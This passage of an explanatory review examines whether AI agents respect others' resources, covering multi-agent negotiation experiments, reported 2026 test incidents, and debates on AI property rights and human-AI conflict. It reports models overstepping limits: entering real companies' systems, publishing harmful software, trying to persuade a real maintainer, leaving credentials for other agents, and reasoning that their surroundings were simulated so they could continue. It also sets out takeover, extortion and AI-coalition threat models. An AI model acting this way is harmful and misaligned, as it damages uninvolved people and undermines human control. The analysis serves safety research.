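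A more useful side result is that ChatGPT, without a profile, was consistently generous when dividing money, more so than people in rich countries usually are. This fits the suggestion that assistant training makes models bad at bargaining for themselves. None of these studies gives a model something it needs and then offers it an equally good replacement, which would be a better test of attachment.

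### Taking turns on one computer

Respect is easier to test in language models than attachment, because models now work in large groups and compete for things they use. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents separate tasks and one computer to share. Each agent had to rebuild a program, given only the finished version and its manual. The agent had to run the program to find out what it did, so without computer time it could make almost no progress before its deadline.

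The agents negotiated for time. Each one asked for a place in the queue and a number of minutes, bid credits from a limited budget, and could send private messages to the others. They then voted on the order, which they were instructed to base mainly on the bids, and a scheduler carried out the result. When everyone had finished a task, each agent wrote a report on what had happened and carried its notes into the next task.

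Across more than 1,500 recorded runs with eight models, the agents developed rules that nobody had given them. Some pairs agreed to take turns. Some agents let another go first, despite bidding more, because the other agent was closer to its deadline. Agents also kept earlier promises when breaking them would have got them computer time sooner. One explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

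This seems to show respect for promises more than for possessions. An agent couldn't run anything outside its own slot, so it couldn't take time the scheduler had already given to another agent. As in the fruit market with posted offers, the environment prevented theft. The agents could only choose whether to honor a claim to a future slot.

Many of them also had a selfish reason to honor it. One agent gave way early to "bank the goodwill" for a later round, when it would need a longer slot. Another kept its promise to protect its reputation, but noted that the combined vote would probably give it the place it wanted anyway. The lasting rules appeared only when agents could remember earlier tasks, as we would expect if they were restraining themselves because they would meet again. One could test this by telling the agents which round was the last and seeing whether they still kept their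 promises.

Newer and more capable models made and followed such rules more often than older or lightweight ones, which tended to rely on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first. This fits the convergence hypothesis, which predicts clearer boundaries as agents become more capable. But newer models are also trained differently, and the training data for all of them includes a great deal of text about keeping one's word.

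The rules didn't protect everyone equally, because some agents formed coalitions and voted for a partner even when an outsider had made a similar request under similar conditions. Kumar and colleagues also mention that, outside their experiment, coding agents have held on to shared resources too long and shut down another program to free up the computer it was using.

### Rules that agents invent, and rules that people suggest

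In an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They began to manage the store with labels, including HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" (*The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026). The labels mostly spread by imitation, though agents sometimes came up with the same one independently.

The label "owner" is the closest that any agents in these studies came to marking something as belonging to one of them. But programmers use the word every day for the person responsible for a file, so coding agents' use of it is poor evidence that they invented it independently. It's also unclear how often other agents obeyed the labels, or what happened to an agent that ignored one, so the labels alone don't show that agents respected each other's claims.

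The same paper describes agents defending a wiki's pages. When a moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ" so that the copies would be deleted last. This counts as defence because the agents went to some trouble to keep what they had, but we can't tell whether they would have cared who kept the pages as long as the contents survived.

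*TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated world also defended territory, repeatedly targeting others that entered it. They did this when resources were abundant, whereas Hume expected the opposite and a hummingbird should guard its flowers when food is less plentiful. The paper explains this by saying that agents under less pressure to survive had less need to cooperate. Another possibility is that the agents were following stories about rulers and rivals. One agent wrote of asserting "dominance in the area", which is an odd aim when resources are plentiful.

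Instructions can also determine how much restraint agents show. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), researchers told some agents to be altruistic and others to be selfish, then measured how long their simulated societies lasted. Behavior also varied by model. Groups running DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting their effort and lasted nearly the full 50 steps, while groups running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled earlier on more cautious norms and mostly kept to them.

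*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes from studies like these that the payoffs of a game alone can't explain a language model's norms. An experimenter sets a simple learning program's reward, and so can work out what it stands to gain, but what a language model treats as important comes from its training and instructions. For the same reason, these experiments can't show which rules language models would settle on if they followed only their own interests.

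Property requires third parties to enforce claims, and two of the reviewed studies bear on whether language models do this. In one, 12 copies of the same model repeatedly decided how much to give each other and could give up resources to punish others. Claude models punished rarely and ended up slightly better off, while Gemini models punished so much that they lost resources. In the other, agents learned to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But when the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly everyone cheating, and the agents turned on anyone who punished a cheat. The researchers think the agents saw such punishment as a disturbance of order. Language models can therefore enforce rules as bystanders, but those rules don't necessarily protect anyone's possessions.

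### Entering other people's computers

The agents in these experiments dealt only with other agents. During tests in 2026, language models also gained access to computer systems belonging to people who had no part in the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, describes four cases involving its Claude models. In tests of hacking ability, each model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to enter. They stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that come with the public versions.

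The break-ins could have happened for three reasons. The models may not distinguish between systems they are allowed to use and systems that belong to others. They may recognize the distinction but put the task first. Or they may believe their surroundings are simulated and the systems therefore have no real owner.

To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the records, with some of the evidence changed. We would expect a model that draws no boundary to carry on even if it learns that nobody authorized the attack. One that thinks it is in a simulation should stop when it learns that the target is real. One that puts the task first should recognize the harm and carry on anyway.

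Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the company's name was similar to the fictional target's. It barely tried to find out whether it had permission. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that it drew a boundary based on permission.

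An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realized its mistake, as a model that had sincerely believed it was in a simulation would. But when the researchers restarted it, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

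In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that real systems then installed. Along the way, it needed a phone number to open an account, so it searched online for money to pay for one and switched to a free alternative when that failed. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behavior, although Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal beyond completing its task.

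Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger evidence that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its actions much. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, which makes the belief in a simulation look partly like an excuse for putting the task first. But the model did stop when the evidence became unambiguous, so the boundary had some influence on it.

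### What happened when the target was a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. It counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project by persuading its maintainer.

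iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but it seems to have treated the people there as part of the test. A model can thus judge correctly that a website is real and still be wrong about whether the people using it have a claim to be left alone.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent left its own login details for other agents taking the same test to find, and later added instructions for working together. This resembles the paperclip makers that pool their steel because they share a goal. It suggests that an agent can ignore outsiders' boundaries without trying to keep its own resources for itself.

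According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. So we can't tell from this incident alone whether the model put its task first or thought nobody would be harmed. Anthropic's reruns are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 can put its task first, because in them it carried on while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

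These tests also ask models to do things that people would normally consider violations. A model told to break into one computer has a reason to look for ways around obstacles, and Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how reliably models respect a boundary when a task gives them a reason to cross it than about how often they cross one without such a task.

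Newer models did better in later tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems.

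## Would AI systems respect what humans own?

The models in those tests worked on tasks people had set and owned nothing they could lose by breaking the rules. Future AI systems may pursue goals of their own for years, in a world where people own nearly everything. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argued that such systems could have good reason to respect human property, especially if people let them own property too.

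Barnett expected that well before any AI agent could take over the world, some would have goals that people don't share. People could alter these agents or switch them off at any time, so the agents would have reason to hide their goals, escape, or ask for legal rights. Barnett proposed letting them own property, sign contracts and bring claims in court, while keeping some controls on them.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this was like giving burglars our money so that they don't have to sneak in at night. Wherever the law draws the line, a capable agent that wants something the law denies it will look for ways to get it unnoticed.

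### Does a paperclip maximizer have reason to steal?

Barnett answered by imagining an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. People may deactivate it if it steals, and then it can't make any more clips. If it can own property, it can openly earn money and buy or make clips. It gets more clips by trading, so it should leave other people's steel alone. Barnett's argument doesn't cover an agent that wants to steal for the sake of stealing, but he thinks few possible agents would want that.

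Byrnes extended the example. The AI can get some clips without property rights and more with them. Because it can't get sick, it may get even more if it owns property and also secretly starts a pandemic from which it profits. It might get caught, but it could decide the risk is worth taking. Property rights make honest dealing more attractive, but some dishonest options may still be better for the AI.

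The two disagree most about why people usually leave one another's things alone. Barnett thinks that property, contracts and banks spread because they helped people cooperate, and that people came to care about the rules only afterwards. Hume's account of property is similar. If Barnett is right, rational AI systems that face similar problems should adopt similar rules. But he also expects people to abandon a rule once breaking it reliably benefits them, as many students did when ChatGPT made cheating easy.

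Byrnes thinks that almost everyone has an innate drive to do what the people they respect would approve of. Most of us don't compare the profits of theft with the risk of prison, because we never seriously consider stealing. On this view, people learn the rules from their culture but are born with the motive to follow them. The view is therefore compatible with children respecting ownership more strongly in some societies than in others. In the Chicago survey, a sense of obligation predicted obedience to the law better than fear of penalties did, which somewhat supports Byrnes.

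Byrnes estimates that about 1% of people lack this drive, and asks what would happen if 99% lacked it. Most police officers and judges are honest today, and people will punish a thief even when they gain nothing by it. If 99% of people lacked the drive, police and judges would join the thieves whenever they stood to gain more that way. For agents without the drive, Byrnes would drop the word "norm" and ask only which rules someone has the power to enforce, including against the enforcers.

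Language models may have learned some of this drive from human writing, but in the 2026 incidents some of them entered strangers' computers when a task gave them a reason to. The hardest case for Barnett is an agent that lacks this drive entirely.

### A bargain both sides prefer to fighting

Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon to show that differing goals needn't lead to conflict. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result and skip the fighting.

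Suppose two sides have to divide $100, and either can start a war instead. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if the first side wins with probability *p*, and war costs the first side a fraction *a* of the prize and the second a fraction *b*, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

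Such a deal always exists if the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling, so Fearon asks what could stop rational opponents from reaching it. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't credibly reveal. If both sides are sure of winning, each will demand at least $80 of the $100. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army could fight. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder if it had explained how it planned to win.

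The other main obstacle is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. The same problem can arise in the $100 example. If whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time, attacking first is worth $60, and no split gives both sides that much.

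A change in strength can also make a deal impossible to keep. Suppose two sides divide $100 this year and $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. One side has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth $160 to that side, which is 90% of $200 minus the $20 cost of fighting. If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year, and next year its rival can demand everything. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining side $85 each year, but nothing would make the rising side honor it. People who expect AI systems to overtake them may therefore have reason to shut the systems down early, and a system that foresees this has reason to act first.

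Byrnes raised a different problem. A deal can be better than war for both sides and still be extortion. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic if people double its wealth. People would rather pay than suffer the pandemic, but the same AI or another could make a larger demand five minutes later. As AI systems grew stronger, the deals they would accept would become worse for people. Eventually they might offer people only a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than a fight.

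The arithmetic supports this objection. If one side in Fearon's example has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $70 to that side and −$10 to the other. The stronger side will reject any offer below $70, and the weaker side would rather take nothing than fight.

Barnett conceded that extortion could happen but doubted that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. AI systems would make the economy so much larger that people could still retire comfortably. Barnett may be right about how well people would live, but they could become richer and still lose control of what they own.

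Barnett also suggested that AI systems might protect weaker agents because every AI will one day be outdated itself, much as people protect the elderly because they expect to grow old. But an AI gains from protecting weaker agents, rather than taking what it can from them, only if its stronger successors will treat it better for having done so.

### When the challenger is stronger

In the hawk-dove game, equally strong robots have reason to respect possession when the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. Suppose instead that robot A is determined to fight for the battery it holds, and robot B would win that fight with probability *p*. If the battery is worth *V* and losing the fight does B harm *C*, attacking gains B an average of *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*. B should attack when this average is positive, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*).

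With *V* at 4 deliveries and *C* at 6, the threshold is 0.6. In the last column of the table, A and B can bargain first. B won't accept less than it would gain by attacking, so A can keep at most the rest of the battery's value.

| B's chance of winning (*p*) | Average gain from attacking | Most that A can keep by bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
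| 1 | 4 | 0 |

Barnett is right that even a much stronger B needn't fight. If B has a 90% chance of winning, A can hand over something worth three deliveries, and neither robot gets damaged. But Byrnes is right that such a peace protects very little of what A had. A purely self-interested B has reason to leave A the whole battery only if B's chance of winning is 60% or less.

Software may also have less to lose than a robot. If B can restore itself from a backup, so that it loses only half a delivery when defeated, the threshold falls to 11%, and B should attack even holders that would beat it in most fights.

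### Courts, allies, repeated dealing and doubt

Suppose B has a 90% chance of winning, so that an attack is worth three deliveries to it. Now suppose the depot has a court. Whenever the court catches B with a stolen battery, it returns the battery to A and fines B four deliveries' worth of credit. B no longer gains by attacking if the court catches more than 42% of thieves.

Protecting an unguarded battery takes a better court, because B can take it without risking defeat in a fight. With the same fine, the court must catch more than half of thieves. Byrnes gave his imaginary pandemic-maker a 40% chance of getting caught. At that rate, B still gains an average of 0.8 deliveries by taking the unguarded battery. Only a fine of more than six deliveries would deter it. A large enough fine can make up for poor detection, but only if B owns enough to cover it. The court can't fine a robot that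 owns nothing, and few penalties would deter one that expects its owner to scrap it anyway.

If the other robots defend A and reduce B's chance of winning to 50%, B can expect to lose more than it gains by attacking. But helping A uses up their time and charge. Many people would help because they think it is right, but robots that only calculate would help only if they expected something in return, such as A's help when someone attacks them.

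Challengers can find allies too. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but B recruits a partner, and together they have a 90% chance of beating A. They split the battery's value if they win, and each loses six deliveries if they don't. Each partner then gains an average of 1.2 deliveries by attacking, whereas B would lose on average by attacking alone. Byrnes fears a coalition like this, in which AI systems agree to take what humans own and divide it among themselves.

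*The case for AI property rights* replies that AI systems would hesitate to take people's property if the same law protected their own, because any of them could be next. In the depot, B's partner should refuse to join if joining raises its chance of losing its own battery later by more than 30 percentage points (30% of 4 is 1.2). This reason is weaker if the AI systems can agree to take only from humans. Learning agents have settled into stable pecking orders based only on who the opponent was, so a distinction between humans and machines might also be stable.

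Repeated dealing helps if A has something to sell. If each deal with A is worth half a delivery to B, and an attack would end their dealings, B should leave A alone as long as it expects more than six further deals. Unlike the gunslingers, B holds back because it gains more from dealing with A than from taking A's battery, not because it fears retaliation.

An attacker's doubt about a holder's strength can protect a weak holder. Suppose B knows it has a 90% chance of winning if A is weak and a 30% chance if A is strong. Attacking would gain B three deliveries on average against a weak A and lose it three against a strong one, so B should hold back if it thinks A is more likely to be strong. A weak A is then safe as long as B can't tell, but a strong A that looks weak may have to fight. People might lose some of this protection if AI systems became much better at judging what people could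 do to them.

### Giving AI systems property of their own

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, work out in detail the proposal that Barnett's post had drawn on. They model humans and AI systems as two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
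| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they each end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think that current law makes this prisoner's dilemma hard to escape. AI companies own their systems, so a company can delete a system and keep whatever it earns. A system that expects to be deleted has little more to lose by rebelling.

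Humans and AIs can't prevent conflict by signing a contract not to attack, because the winner might leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting them make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes. The AI would need the right to own property, because otherwise anyone could take its payment. It would also need the right to sue people who damage it. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

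In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein think these gains make private law rights more credible than a simple right not to be shut down. People also gain from keeping their promise when they contract with AI systems, but a right not to be shut down mostly transfers value from people to the systems, so the systems would expect people to withdraw it later.

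Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people presumably also had the norm-following drive that Byrnes describes, so the evidence can't show that trade would restrain agents that lack this drive.

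The model's numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on trust. If one side attacks, the other still does better by attacking too (1,000 instead of 0). So when lasting trade is worth 5,001, a player should keep the peace only if it is more than 99.9% confident that the other won't attack. When trade is worth 10,000, 17% confidence is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognize that peace and war are both equilibria here. They argue that granting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate, so the law could help both sides expect peace, just as a traffic light helps drivers know what to expect from each other.

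Trade also has to last. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later gains less than earlier ones, cooperation would generally just need more rounds to win. That is true only if they value later gains very slightly less. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of being the last. Trade then brings an average of 3,000 in total, and attacking remains better however patient the players are. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the chance of it ending in any round must be less than 0.06%.

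AI systems might stop respecting what humans own if people have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI can gain from hiring people even if it is better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI earns 100 credits an hour from research and could service its computers in one hour, while a person would need ten. The AI still gains by paying the person 50 credits for the job, because it can earn 100 by spending that hour on research. But this doesn't protect people if the land and energy they live on are worth more to the AI than their work, which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge might be the case for an AI short of energy.

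Critics also worry that property would help an AI with the wrong goals become dangerous, and some would withhold it until developers are confident about the system's values. In the depot, being able to save and invest might raise B's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could grow rich through peaceful trade and then attack once it no longer needed or feared people. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight and give them no right to copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. They would also base fines on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

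They argue that the risk is still worth taking because a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting it rights would at worst delay the conflict. This follows from the payoffs they assume, but it is less convincing if people could have kept control of the AI long enough to replace it with a safer one. The limits on wealthy AI systems also need enforcers whom those systems can't bribe or overpower, so the proposal still faces the problem Byrnes raised.

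### Who decides what counts as an owner

Salib and Goldstein don't require an AI to be conscious before it can own things. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain why a community might not need to settle whether an AI is conscious. They regard personhood as a status that communities confer, made up of rights and duties that can be granted separately. A court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owners are out of reach, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly to recognize the local Māori people's duty to care for it as an ancestor.

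Leibo and colleagues consider an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A community could make the system itself answerable without giving it a vote. A court could then seize its money or stop its software.

For this to work, the system must have what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable identity that others can find and hold responsible. They suggest official registration or a cryptographic identity. Without one, an AI could move its money to a copy under another name before the court acted. The penalty matters too. If an AI wants paperclips to exist and has a thousand other copies making them, stopping one copy might hardly deter it, but seizing its steel would.

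Human ownership also depends on a community recognizing it. At present, people do most of the work in the police forces, courts and banks that protect property. If AI systems took over most of that work, what people owned would depend on whether those systems continued to enforce people's claims.
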